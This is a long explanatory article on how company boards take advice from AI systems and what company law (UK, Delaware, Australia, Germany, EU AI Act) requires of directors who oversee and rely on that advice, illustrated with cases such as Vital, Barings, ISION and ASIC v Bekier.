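# Human oversight of AI advice to company boards: code, outputs, confidentiality and the articles of association

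## How company boards take advice from AI systems

Company directors now consult AI systems before they vote. The systems summarize the meeting papers, suggest questions for managers, look for weaknesses in proposals and sometimes recommend a decision. An *advisory AI* is an AI system that informs or recommends a board decision but has no legal power to make it. The directors remain responsible for the decision, so they have to oversee the AI. Human oversight of advisory AI means understanding how the system reaches its advice, checking that advice, controlling where the board's information goes, and making sure the system follows the company's own rules.

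### Boards, articles and duties

A company is a legal person, separate from the shareholders who own it, and the shareholders elect a board of directors to make decisions for it. In *Robots in the Boardroom*, a 2017 study of AI and company law, Florian Möslein likens the board to the company's brain, with authority over all but the most fundamental decisions. In practice, directors leave the daily running of the business to executives and keep the large decisions, such as those on strategy, major borrowing and takeovers.

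British and American companies have one-tier boards, on which executives and outside (non-executive) directors vote on the same proposals. A German stock corporation has a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. Nobody may sit on both. German supervisory directors will therefore mostly want help examining managers' proposals, while a British board may use the same AI tool both to shape a proposal and to test it.

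Every company has an internal rulebook, which British lawyers call the *articles of association*. Australians call it a constitution, South Africans call it a memorandum of incorporation, and Americans split it between a charter and bylaws. The articles set out how directors vote, which powers they may delegate and, in some companies, how much they may borrow without asking the shareholders. Directors must obey the articles, and in a British company only the shareholders can change them, normally by a three-quarters majority of the votes cast.

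The two legal duties that matter most for a director who takes advice are care and independent judgment. Mondaq's *Deploying AI To Assist Board Decision-Making* explains both as they stand in the UK's Companies Act 2006. The duty of care requires a director to work with the skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in that job, plus any greater expertise the director has. Under the duty of independent judgment, directors must make up their own minds and think critically about advice before giving it weight. If they do this honestly, courts in many countries will leave the decision alone under the business judgment rule, even when it turns out badly.

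### From assistance to autonomy

Möslein sorts AI by who holds the right to decide. With *assisted* AI, the machine performs particular tasks and people make all the decisions. With *augmented* AI, people and machines share decision rights and learn from one another. *Autonomous* AI makes the decisions itself, because people have come to trust it or because the decision needs more speed or data than a human can manage. Software that summarises a takeover target's accounts is assisted AI. It would be augmented AI if its verdict counted as one of seven board votes, and autonomous AI if it bought the target without human approval. Möslein treats the scale as a continuum and draws the legally important line between supporting directors and replacing them.

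Advisory AI formally only assists the board, but in practice it can come to do more than that. Board Agenda's *No time to waste to regulate AI on the board* (2024) reports a concern that a board might rely on an AI so heavily that it gains an effective veto, even though it has no legal vote.

Most company laws bar AI systems from serving as directors by requiring directors to be natural persons, meaning human beings. Delaware and California require this explicitly, and Germany requires it for both its main types of company. The UK requires at least one director to be human but lets a company hold another seat, though people often list it with the stricter jurisdictions. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015 but had not brought it into force when Möslein wrote. Liechtenstein also lets legal entities sit on boards. Even under these looser rules, an AI system could not itself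 be a director, because it is not a legal entity. Somebody would first have to set up a company around it, which Möslein thinks some jurisdictions might allow.

The case for human directors is mostly about accountability. Company law relies on personal liability and performance pay to influence directors, but a machine has no money to lose and isn't motivated by pay. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ, who adds that nobody could vouch for a bot as fit and proper to serve. Möslein does see an advantage in machine directors. They have little reason to divert the company's assets or opportunities to themselves, so the rules on conflicts of interest would be needed less. That advantage doesn't help a company that has lost money through a careless decision and needs someone to sue.

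### Vital, the algorithm that was not a director

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced that it had put an algorithm called Vital (Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences) on its board. The firm acknowledged Vital as "an equal member of its Board of Directors", in a press release quoted by *Talk About Board Diversity! An Artificial Intelligence Director!* (2014), a sceptical post on a site for corporate lawyers. Vital scanned the financing, clinical trials, intellectual property and earlier funding rounds of companies the firm might back, according to Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*. The firm had already used it to help approve two investments, in Insilico Medicine and Pathway Pharmaceuticals.

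Vital never became a director under Hong Kong law, although newspapers reported that it was the world's first AI company director and had a vote. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, said in 2017 that its human directors treated Vital as a board member "with observer status", which ordinarily means attending meetings without voting. Möslein, who records the remark, notes that Vital did not at first have an equal vote on all financial decisions. Charles Groome, also of the firm, told Business Insider in the original report that the software was "not what you'd call AI at this stage".

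A correction was therefore available from the first week, but the story that Vital had a vote persisted. This may be partly because of how the story spread. The newsletter *Things That Caught My Attention* pointed out at the time that the press release cited Business Insider, which cited another news site, which cited the press release. Twelve years later, *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) still credits Vital with "actual voting rights". INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* also gives it full voting power, but concedes that the algorithm was really a faster data analyst.

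Vital may still have had considerable influence. Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, a repost of a 2017 Nikkei article, reports that Kaminskiy believed the fund would have gone under without Vital by investing in "overhyped projects". Kaminskiy was a founder praising his own tool, and nobody ran the fund without Vital for comparison. But he also said the board had agreed not to invest without Vital's corroboration, which is a lot of power for an observer.

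Most later appointments have been as observers or advisers. Bana and Julka list Aiden Insight, which the Abu Dhabi group International Holding Company named as a non-voting observer in 2024, and Alice Ing, a virtual adviser to the board of the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales. The exception is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which appointed an AI called SKAI with voting rights in 2025. The fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law, and that SKAI stays on the board as a pilot. Even SKAI counts as augmented on Möslein's scale, because it votes alongside people.

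### What directors use AI for in 2026

Boards far more commonly use AI in ordinary ways, and most of the survey evidence on this comes from businesses that sell to boards. OnBoard, which makes board software, ran the *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026). Diligent, a competitor, was a partner in the poll reported in *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026). Orgbrain, a third software firm, worked with the Norwegian School of Economics on the survey behind *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026). The rest of the evidence comes from two audit and consulting firms, in PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) and Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), which Deloitte produced with a professional body for company secretaries and governance lawyers.

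| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI in board work |
|---|---|---|
| OnBoard | 531 governance professionals, about four in five of them in the US | 92% of directors in the past six months |
| Nolen | 104 directors of US public companies | 82% in the past six months |
| Lang and colleagues | 777 usable responses from Norway, 717 on this question | 73%, counting occasional users and experimenters |
| PwC | About 600 directors of US public companies | 40% "in their oversight role" |
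| Deloitte | 92 public and 14 private companies, mostly through their secretaries and lawyers | 71% of public-company respondents did not know |

The spread from 40% to 92% is partly due to differences in the questions. OnBoard and Nolen count trying a chatbot once in six months as use, whereas the 40%, from PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation*, covers directors who say they use AI in overseeing the company. The samples also differ. Lang and colleagues recruited through board networks and LinkedIn, found that 57% of their respondents used AI every day, and call their figures an upper bound. Most directors have probably used AI for some board task, but probably only a minority use it regularly for oversight. Deloitte's figure may matter most for supervision, because the people who administer boards often can't say whether their directors use AI at all. Many boards also have no policy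 on directors' use of AI.

Directors most often use AI to summarise board papers. *Faster, Smarter, Safer?* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes directors discovering that a tool can summarise a 200-page board pack, the set of papers sent out before a meeting, in seconds. OnBoard found that 54% of directors who use AI summarise board documents with it. This is about half of all the directors in its sample, compared with roughly 30% in Nolen's. Among Norwegian users, 40% reported using AI for pre-reading, 20% for risk assessment and 19% for strategic scenarios.

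Minutes are almost as common a use of AI in OnBoard's results, at 53%, though small charities raise that figure. They are the leading use among non-profit directors, at 71%, and OnBoard points out that one person on such boards may be both director and administrator. Commercial directors mostly use AI to summarise and research. Lewis Silkin warns that meeting platforms often have automatic note-taking switched on by default, so boards may also use it without asking for it.

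Some directors use AI to prepare for board debates. Nolen found that 37% of directors on risk committees had used it to draft or refine questions for management, compared with 20% of other directors. Birchall gives more elaborate examples, which come from the chief executive of Diligent. Executives have built digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult discussions, one chief executive has the AI play an activist investor, and a director at an acquisitive company asks it to argue against every deal. Because Diligent sells such tools, these examples show what is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is. There is firmer evidence from Lloyds Banking Group, which in April 2026 became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London-listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. It uses the agent to plan agendas and for analysis before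 high-level meetings.

AI advice appeals to directors because they are part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the managers they are supposed to oversee. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, argues that AI reduces this dependence by giving directors analysis that only management used to have. She works for Board Intelligence, another software vendor, but the dependence is real, and Bana and Julka describe it too. They also describe a trial at the Austrian company Giesswein, where AI helped executives more by interrupting habits of thought and slowing the discussion down than by supplying answers. It helped only when people engaged with it critically.

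In Norway, 53% of directors were comfortable with AI as decision support, but only 13% with AI as a decision-maker. In Board Intelligence's *Board Value Index Summer 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 400 non-executives, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% said their boards were reviewing which decisions humans should keep.

### The parts of an advisory AI

Tarnbrook plc, an invented English company, owes £20 million and has capital and reserves of £30 million, which is roughly what its shareholders have paid in plus the profits it has kept. Its managers want to buy a competitor with a new loan of £28 million, which would raise total borrowing to £48 million. A director asks the board's advisory AI for the main risks of the deal.

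Ordinary software, written by programmers as *source code*, receives the director's question, checks who is asking and works out which documents that person may see. A *retrieval* step then searches the board papers for passages that look relevant, perhaps the valuation, the loan terms and a clause from the articles. The software joins these passages to the question and to a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions such as "give a page reference for every figure", and sends the whole text to an AI model. The model uses its *weights*, billions of numbers set during training, to compute the answer one fragment of a word at a time. *Logs* can record the question, the passages, the version of the model and the answer, if someone has set them up to do so.

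Each part can fail while the others work properly. If Tarnbrook's document store still holds last year's loan agreement, the answer may give the wrong debt figure however good the model is. A system prompt that asks for five short bullet points may cause the model to leave out a sixth risk. A bug in the code could show the chief executive a confidential paper about the chief executive's own pay. If the vendor replaces the model between two meetings, the same question may produce different advice. Without logs, Tarnbrook would struggle to find out afterwards which of these had happened. The remedies also differ, since a company secretary can remove an old loan agreement but nobody at Tarnbrook can repair a model's weights by reading them.

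The vendor OnBoard says its tool draws answers from the board's minutes and documents and applies the access limits already in place for committees and conflicts of interest. It also promises "no hallucinations", meaning no invented facts. Retrieving the right minutes is not enough to guarantee this, because the model still composes the answer and can misreport what they contain.

How much of an AI system a board can supervise depends heavily on which tool its directors use. Among the Norwegian users, 82% used public services such as ChatGPT and 29% used board software with built-in AI, with some using both. With a public chatbot, the director supplies the question and the documents, and the vendor controls nearly everything else. A company that commissions its own tool can write the system prompt, tidy the document store and keep the logs. It will usually still rent the model, unless it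 runs one with openly published weights on its own machines.

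## The duty to supervise: what company law asks of directors who rely on AI

Directors can hand work to an AI system in two ways, which company law treats differently. If Tarnbrook's board let software approve every purchase below £50,000, it would be *delegating* a power, because the software could commit the company's money. A director who asks the software about the risks of buying the competitor is only *relying* on information, because the board still makes the decision. Directors who delegate must supervise what the delegate does, while those who rely on advice need good reasons to trust it and must also think about it for themselves.

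Advisory AI falls under the rules on reliance, since it has no power to decide. But if Tarnbrook's directors spent two years approving whatever the system recommended, a court might conclude that they had delegated their decisions without ever voting to do so. Boards therefore need to know the rules on both reliance and delegation.

### Delegating a power to a machine

The best-known English ruling on supervision concerns Barings, a London bank that collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, ran up and hid huge losses. The government applied to disqualify former directors of the bank. In that case, *In Re Barings Plc*, Jonathan Parker J held in November 1998 that directors have a continuing duty to know enough about the company's business to do their job. They may delegate to people below them, if the articles allow it, and may trust those people's competence and integrity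 to a reasonable extent. But they must still supervise the tasks they delegate. The judge did not say how much supervision is enough because, in his view, quoted in the case study *Directors’ Duties*, no single rule could fit every case.

Under this ruling, a director can supervise a competent and honest subordinate a little less closely. Directors can test a program's competence, but the program has no job or reputation to lose when it gets something wrong, which is a reason to supervise it more closely. On the other hand, a board can log everything the software does and ask it the same question fifty times, which it couldn't do with a finance director. Möslein favours caution and would have people double-check any decision that a machine makes. He also borrows from German rules on algorithmic trading, which require securities firms to keep their systems stable, limit what those systems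 can trade and prevent erroneous orders. A board that let software approve purchases could similarly cap each purchase and the daily total.

A board may breach its duty of care if it adopts AI without any process for validating the outputs, according to Mondaq. English judges have held directors liable for inaction before. In the Lexi Holdings litigation, the High Court declared two directors in breach because of their "total inactivity", and liable for the losses this caused, according to the appeal judgment published by The National Archives.

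Boards cannot delegate everything, however well they supervise. Möslein quotes the New Zealand case *Dairy Containers v NZI Bank* (1995), in which Thomas J accepted that directors must delegate much of their power to executives, especially over daily operations, but held that they cannot delegate "the management function itself". American courts likewise stop directors from delegating core management duties. Most countries do not define these duties, but Swiss legislative materials describe them as setting the company's strategic goals, choosing the means to reach them and checking progress. Whether Tarnbrook should buy a competitor with borrowed money looks like a strategic question on any of these definitions, so its board should not leave the answer to software, though it can delegate routine tasks such as ordering office supplies.

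For powers outside the core, what directors can delegate depends largely on the articles. Many English companies use the Model Articles, a standard set that applies unless a company adopts its own. Article 5 lets directors delegate their powers "to such person or committee" as they think fit. Möslein explains that, read literally, this excludes machines, which are neither people nor committees, so directors could use AI only as an assistant. But he thinks the article's purpose, which is to let boards organise management efficiently, would justify a wider reading that includes machines. The literal reading looks stronger for now, because "person" in English legislation covers human beings, companies and other bodies, and software is none of these. A board can avoid the question by delegating the power to a named employee who uses the software, which also gives the board a human delegate to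 supervise.

The wording of company law raises similar problems elsewhere. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, a board committee can exercise most of the board's powers, but the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every committee member to be a director and every director to be a natural person. Australian boards may delegate to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person", but the directors are responsible for the delegate's actions as if they had acted themselves. They avoid that responsibility only if they believed throughout, on reasonable grounds, that the delegate would respect the directors' duties and the company's constitution. They must also have believed that the delegate was reliable and competent, after making any inquiry that the circumstances called for. Even if "any other person" could include software, directors would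 find it hard to show that they met these conditions for a tool whose vendor can replace the model between meetings.

### Legal protection for directors who rely on advice

Delaware and Australia both have statutory protections for directors who rely on other people. In Germany the protection comes from the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, and is named after the ISION case, which a Universität Bremen case list dates to 20 September 2011. *Beratung der Geschäftsleitung durch Spezialisten als Ausweg aus der Haftung?* (Strohn, 2012) goes through the German conditions one by one.

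| | Delaware, section 141(e) | Australia, section 189 | Germany, ISION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose information or advice counts | Company records; officers, employees and board committees; any other person with the relevant professional or expert competence | Employees; professional advisers and experts; other directors and officers; committees on which the director did not serve | An independent member of a profession, qualified on the question |
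| What the director must do | Rely in good faith, and reasonably believe that an outside adviser is competent; the company must have chosen that adviser with reasonable care | Rely in good faith, after an independent assessment; have reasonable grounds to think an employee or expert competent | Give the adviser all the relevant facts and documents, then check the answer for plausibility |
| What the director gains | Full protection | A presumption that the reliance was reasonable, which an opponent can disprove | No liability even if the advice was wrong, but the director must prove the conditions |

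Neither statute fits software well, because both protect reliance on persons. The Delaware statute requires directors to be natural persons but refers to outside advisers simply as persons, so a consulting firm can qualify. An AI model is not a legal person of any kind. The Australian section covers any "expert", but the advice must fall within "the person's" competence.

A director who relied on a general-purpose chatbot would have a weak argument that its vendor was the real adviser, since the vendor never looked at the takeover, gave no opinion on it, and has expertise in building models, not in valuing competitors. Delaware also requires that the adviser presented the information to the corporation and was selected with reasonable care on the corporation's behalf. An answer that a director got from a personal ChatGPT account the night before the meeting meets neither requirement. Delaware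 directors may also rely on company records. A saved AI summary might conceivably count as one, but a court would have good reason to treat it differently because it can misstate the records it summarizes.

Directors are safer relying on AI analysis if a person has checked it first. Suppose a finance director uses AI to analyse a loan, checks the analysis and presents it as her own. The other directors are then relying on an officer of the company, and both statutes cover that kind of reliance. They would be in a worse position if they knew she had forwarded the output unread, because they would no longer have good grounds for trusting it.

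Australian directors must also assess the advice independently. Mondaq's *Crown directors dealt a winning hand as ASIC backs off* explains that they have to bring their own minds to it, and that a director with special knowledge may need to look harder. Paying "lip service" to the advice is not enough. In a case described by the law firm Holding Redlich, the Australian regulator, ASIC, argued that a company director, Mr Ryan, could not reasonably rely on legal advice because he knew, or had shut his eyes to the possibility, that its assumptions were inaccurate. The court, impressed by his evidence, accepted that he had assessed the advice independently and relied on it reasonably. Assumptions could cause more trouble with AI, because a law firm normally writes them down and a language model may leave them out unless asked. The reliance cases so far are mostly about reliance on people. Cornwalls'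 *Director Reliance on Management* discusses one of them, *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), on executives' reliance on others.

Directors who fall outside these protections have not necessarily broken the law. Someone suing them still has to prove carelessness, which is especially hard in Delaware. According to the state's guide to company law, courts intervene only when directors depart drastically from what a careful person would do. A company's charter may also excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty.

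The UK's Companies Act has no reliance clause like those in Delaware and Australia. According to Mondaq, by analogy with the cases on professional advice, the outcome is likely to depend on whether the director had reason to doubt the output, whether the tool was fit for the purpose and whether the director asked all reasonable questions. It also matters whether the director could have been expected to form a view without help. None of these factors requires the adviser to be a person. English law may therefore protect a director who used AI carefully better than the Delaware and Australian statutes do, even though those statutes look more generous.

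### How the ISION conditions apply to AI

Strohn discusses two German cases in which directors followed wrong advice, and the outcomes differed because of how the directors had taken that advice. In the earlier case, a managing director asked an auditor whether his company was insolvent, was told it was not, and went on making payments. The court dismissed the claim against him. In ISION, a management board asked a law firm a difficult question about raising capital, followed the firm's favourable answer and was held liable.

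Freshfields' *AI, Boardrooms and the Law* (2026) reports that German-language scholars now want boards to treat AI output much like advice from a human expert, with allowances for the differences. These differences are large for some of the conditions for relying on expert advice and small for others.

The duty to give the adviser all the relevant facts and documents carries over fairly well to AI. At Tarnbrook, somebody would have to check that the model received the current loan agreement and the valuation, and the company could later use the logs to prove it. But Strohn expects directors to discuss with the expert what information is needed, and a good expert will notice a missing document and ask for it. Directors lose that safeguard with a language model, which may answer from whatever it has.

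Independence is harder to secure. Strohn would not let the lawyer who drafted a contract also review it for the board, because that lawyer will want to show that the work was sound. A company's own legal department can usually advise, but its independence becomes doubtful if management has already settled on a plan and only wants a legal justification for it. An AI model has no fees or job at stake, but its review can still lack independence. If Tarnbrook's managers used a model to write the takeover paper and the directors then ask the same model to criticise it, the model may well miss the same things twice. If the managers also write the system prompt, they can bias the answer before the directors ask anything. Tarnbrook could reduce both risks by reviewing papers with a different model and giving the company secretary control of the prompt.

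Professional qualification is the condition that is hardest to apply to AI. The German court requires a *Berufsträger*, a member of a profession such as law or auditing, with the right expertise for the question. Strohn points out that a specialist in residential tenancies could hardly advise on a difficult point of share law. A general-purpose model has no licence or declared speciality, and it can be much better at one task than at another that looks similar. Directors could offer the model's test results on the relevant kind of question instead of a qualification. A court might accept them, but doing so would change the ISION test.

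The plausibility check exists to stop directors from relying on a favourable opinion that they commissioned only for cover. Strohn expects them to read the opinion thoroughly, consider whether it makes sense to them as laypeople, and record why they found it credible. If it runs to several hundred pages, they should ask for a summary. Many directors would now get that summary from AI, which is a poor substitute for one written by the expert because the AI may leave out a qualification that directors need to follow the advice safely.

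Directors have to prove that they met the conditions, so any doubt about whether AI meets them counts against the director. A German board would be unwise to replace its lawyers with a chatbot on a hard legal question. But ISION is about mistakes of law. For a business decision, such as how much to pay for a competitor, the business judgment rule protects German directors if they had no conflict of interest and reasonably believed that they had adequate information and were acting for the company's benefit. AI output can be part of that information.

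### German duties for boards that use AI

German company-law scholars have also listed in more detail what a management board must do when it uses AI. Most of the list applies equally to a supervisory board that uses AI itself. The list is an interpretation of directors' general duties, not a statutory code. On the prevailing view, the board itself must decide whether and how far the company will use AI. It may let employees run the system if it selects, instructs and supervises them carefully.

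Directors need a basic understanding of the tool, including its uses, limits and risks, but not an IT expert's knowledge. Everyone who uses the tool should also know the range of results it can produce, so that they notice a result outside that range. This works for a credit model that returns a score between 0 and 100, but a general-purpose language model can return any text, so there is no range to compare its answer with. The closest equivalent is knowing how such models typically fail, for example by misreporting a figure from a document they were given.

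The board must arrange *test runs* to show that the tool does its job in the company's own setting, so a vendor's benchmark results are not enough. Tarnbrook could give its system the papers for some past acquisitions and compare the warnings with what later went wrong. It would have to watch for hindsight, because the model may have been trained on later news reports of how a well-publicised deal turned out. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so Tarnbrook would need to ask each test question several times. It would also need to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

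Where a tool allows *adaptation*, the board must fit it to the company, such as to its appetite for risk or the laws that apply to it. Tarnbrook can do this with its own tool, but a director who uses a public chatbot can adapt very little. It would be odd if this lightened the director's duties, and for an important decision the better conclusion is that the director chose the wrong tool.

*Continuous monitoring* covers where the tool gets its information, how it evaluates that information and what results it produces. WilmerHale's *AI and Directors' Duties* treats AI as changing how UK directors carry out their duties without adding new ones. It suggests that boards receive reports on incidents, error rates and any drift in a model's performance, and have independent reviewers examine the controls. These suggestions suit AI that handles thousands of customer enquiries. An advisory tool that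 a board consults before eight meetings a year may produce too few answers for a meaningful error rate, so it makes more sense to check a sample of them thoroughly. The board also has to know that the tool is in use, and the Deloitte survey suggests that boards often don't.

The people in charge must be able to stop the system at any time. German lawyers derive this *off-switch* requirement from the statutory duty to detect threats to the company's survival early. The system also needs protection against outside attacks and a fallback in case it breaks down. A director can turn off an advisory chatbot by closing the window, but remaining able to decide without it is harder. A German board may not bind itself in advance to a machine's conclusions, and Deep Knowledge Ventures came close to doing this with its rule against investing without Vital's corroboration. Under that rule, the firm could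 have switched Vital off at any time, but it would then have had to stop investing.

The board must also make sure that the data are good enough and that the system respects data-protection law and does not discriminate. The business judgment rule does not cover breaches of binding legal rules. Finally, the board should document why it chose the tool and how it used it. Directors need this record to defend themselves, because German law requires them to prove that they acted properly. For a language model, the record should include the model version and the documents supplied, because the question alone is not enough to reconstruct an answer.

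Directors who meet these duties are not liable for individual errors by the algorithm, on four conditions:

- The algorithm works reliably.
- It does not make unlawful decisions.
- There are no conflicts of interest.
- The board oversees how it works, at least in its fundamentals, and documents this properly.

Reliability is the hardest of these for a language model. Suppose Tarnbrook's tests show that its system misreads one loan term in fifty. A tired director may do worse, but a long loan agreement can easily contain more than fifty terms, so the directors should expect a mistake in it. If they knew the error rate and had nobody check the terms that mattered, they would struggle to attribute the resulting loss to an individual error.

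An advisory system does not make decisions, so the natural equivalent of the condition about unlawful decisions is that the system should not recommend anything the company may not lawfully do. That standard is demanding for a model that will discuss almost any subject, and the directors have to check legality themselves in any case. Conflicts of interest will come mainly from people, such as managers who choose or configure a tool in a way that favours their own proposals. The board has more control over the oversight condition than over the others.

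Möslein argues that banning AI from a board's work could eventually be a breach of duty too, because directors must inform themselves before they decide, and that duty may come to include consulting a machine that handles the data better. Freshfields agrees that not using AI could become a breach in sectors where it is standard and where directors without it are less well informed. For now, German scholars see a duty to use AI only in exceptional cases, mostly those with very large amounts of data and complex calculations. The business judgment rule still protects a board that considers AI and decides against it as too risky.

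### What the EU AI Act adds

Company law leaves boards to work out how much oversight is enough. The EU's AI Act is more explicit, but its requirements depend on how risky it is to use the system for a given purpose. It bans a few uses and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, including those used for listed purposes such as recruiting workers, assessing individuals' creditworthiness and policing. Advising a board on strategy or a takeover is not on the list, so an ordinary advisory tool will usually not count as high-risk.

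It could become high-risk if directors used it for something else. A nomination committee's use of it to rank candidates for chief executive would come close to the Act's entry on recruitment, and a remuneration committee's use of it to evaluate individual executives would come close to the entry on monitoring workers' performance. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile individuals.

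Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A company that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Much of this matches the German list, although that list places the duties on the board and the Act splits them between provider and user.

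The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the Act applies whatever the level of risk. As adopted in 2024, it requires companies that provide or use AI to do what they can to ensure that their staff, and others who use AI on their behalf, understand it well enough. Non-executive directors are not staff, but they probably count among those others when they use AI for board work. The duty does not require them to have engineering expertise or pass an exam. On company law, Freshfields similarly argues that board members need enough AI literacy to assess AI results critically and reject them if necessary.

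The literacy duty took effect in February 2025, and most of the high-risk rules were originally due to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for the listed high-risk uses to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed replacing companies' literacy duty with an obligation on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. Companies should therefore check both duties against the text now in force, not the 2024 version.

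## Independent judgment: taking AI advice without being bound by it

Directors can take advice from an AI system and still make the decision themselves, as long as they weigh the advice and remain free to reject it. If they give up that freedom, they surrender the decision, which lawyers call *abdication*. In *Ownership and Trust*, a study of Delaware and German law, Langenbucher (2025) describes abdication as trading away the board's discretion.

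A director who asks a language model a well-defined question, much as others use a search engine, is clearly still exercising independent judgment. A board that commits itself to doing whatever the model recommends has clearly given up the decision, and Langenbucher expects courts to treat it like a board that promised to obey a human. Even if the model could explain its recommendations, the board would still be at fault for promising in advance to follow them.

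In the English case *Madoff Securities v Raven* (2013), Popplewell J held that directors breach their duty if they let a dominant colleague bamboozle or manipulate them into abandoning their responsibilities altogether. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, applies this to AI and thinks it can also bamboozle a board because its answers sound so confident.

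### Three hard cases

Suppose Tarnbrook's directors ask their AI about forty proposals in two years and accept its recommendation every time. That record proves little by itself, since a good tool and a careful board would often agree. The directors exercised independent judgment if they had their own reasons for accepting and would have refused if those reasons had failed. A court would look for signs of this in the board's papers, such as a question to the finance director or a condition that the board added to a loan. If the papers showed nothing of the kind for any of the forty approvals, the directors would appear to have simply obeyed the AI.

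If a person had such a record of influence, the law might hold that person responsible as well. Under British and Australian law, someone whose instructions the directors habitually follow is a *shadow director*, unless they are a professional adviser, and can owe duties to the company. Bell explains that an AI system cannot be a shadow director because it is not a legal person, and leaves open whether its vendor could be liable. For now, directors who always follow an AI system's advice bear the responsibility alone.

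Bell also worries that directors who all defer to the same AI may stop arguing with one another. The chief executive of Board Intelligence has suggested that an AI could interrupt a meeting to warn directors that they are falling into a trap. Bell takes this as an admission that the technology may stifle or direct discussion. That seems harsh, since such a warning could equally start an argument, provided the directors feel free to ignore it.

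Deep Knowledge Ventures is a harder case, because its board agreed not to invest without Vital's corroboration. The directors could still turn down a company that Vital recommended, but they could not invest in one that it rejected. This is essentially a veto, which Bell finds difficult to reconcile with collective decision-making. In the firm's defence, boards often restrict themselves by policy, for instance by refusing to buy any business without an independent valuation. But that policy only requires the board to get a valuation, whereas Deep Knowledge Ventures needed a favourable result. Its agreement was still just a strict policy if the directors were willing to debate an exception for a company that they wanted and Vital rejected. If they treated Vital's answer as final, they had given it the power to refuse investments.

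The third case is a company whose articles require the board to consult an AI. Ian Jacobsberg, a South African lawyer, argues in Bizcommunity's *How to ensure due diligence when AI is making the decisions* that nothing in his country's Companies Act stops a company from writing such a rule into its memorandum of incorporation or a shareholders' agreement. The directors must still inform themselves, apply their own minds and use their discretion in the company's interests. A consultation rule is compatible with these duties because it adds a step to the decision without ruling out any result.

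German scholars reject a blanket commitment to follow an AI's results because German law makes the members of the management board personally responsible for running the company. They cannot exercise that responsibility over a decision they fixed before seeing the advice. A company can therefore require its directors to consult the AI, but not to follow its advice.

Some clauses would fall between the two. If Tarnbrook's articles let the board depart from the AI's advice only by a two-thirds majority, a simple majority of directors could not reject that advice, much as if the AI had votes of its own. A clause requiring written reasons for any departure would still let the board decide either way, but it would make disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing.

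English law may leave shareholders more room than German law. Under section 173 of the Companies Act 2006, directors do not breach the duty of independent judgment by acting in a way the company's constitution authorises. Shareholders could perhaps use the constitution to authorise a board to follow an AI. The directors would still owe their other duties, including the duty of care, so they could not safely follow advice they had reason to think was wrong.

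Directors can also lose their independence by choosing an adviser that will agree with them. Bell recounts *Fortis Advisors v Krafton* (2026), a Delaware case about a South Korean games company that had bought a studio and might owe a further $250 million under the deal. Krafton's chief executive wanted to avoid paying. The company's lawyers warned that dismissing the studio's key employees would not end the obligation and could lead to a lawsuit. He then turned to ChatGPT for a plan and followed almost all of its recommendations. The court held that Krafton had broken the contract. The case was not about directors' duties, and the chief executive was not dominated by ChatGPT.

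### What *ASIC v Bekier* decided

Bell describes *ASIC v Bekier* as the first Australian judgment to reflect on directors' use of AI. Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court delivered it in Sydney on 5 March 2026. ASIC had sued eleven directors and executives of The Star Entertainment Group, a casino company, for failing to act with care and diligence.

According to Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, the claims concerned Star's dealings with junket operators, firms that bring high-spending gamblers to casinos, and especially with its largest, Suncity. They also concerned what Star told its main bank about China UnionPay cards, which customers were using for disguised gambling payments.

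The court found that Matt Bekier, the former chief executive, had breached his duty in four of the seven instances ASIC alleged (Hanrahan, 2026, *ASIC and The Star*). ASIC also proved all three of its claims against Paula Martin, the former general counsel and company secretary. Two other executives had already settled and admitted liability. In June, Justice Lee fined Bekier A$700,000 and disqualified him for six years, and fined Martin A$400,000 and disqualified her for seven years (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026, *ASIC v Bekier*).

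ASIC's case against the chairman and the six other non-executive directors failed completely. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that the non-executives could rely on the chief executive and the general counsel to bring serious risks to the board, and neither had done so. Some of the relevant information was in the board packs, but managers had buried it in appendices or played it down. Nothing that reached the directors gave them a reason to stop trusting management. The judge still criticised them, and Insurance Business' *Court ruling tests boundaries of board oversight and management duties* notes that the records showed no sustained questioning of managers.

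AI came up because the directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when some critical papers arrived minutes beforehand. Justice Lee was unsympathetic because a board can control the information it receives. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that he suggested "principled and transparent" use of new technology might relieve part of the overload.

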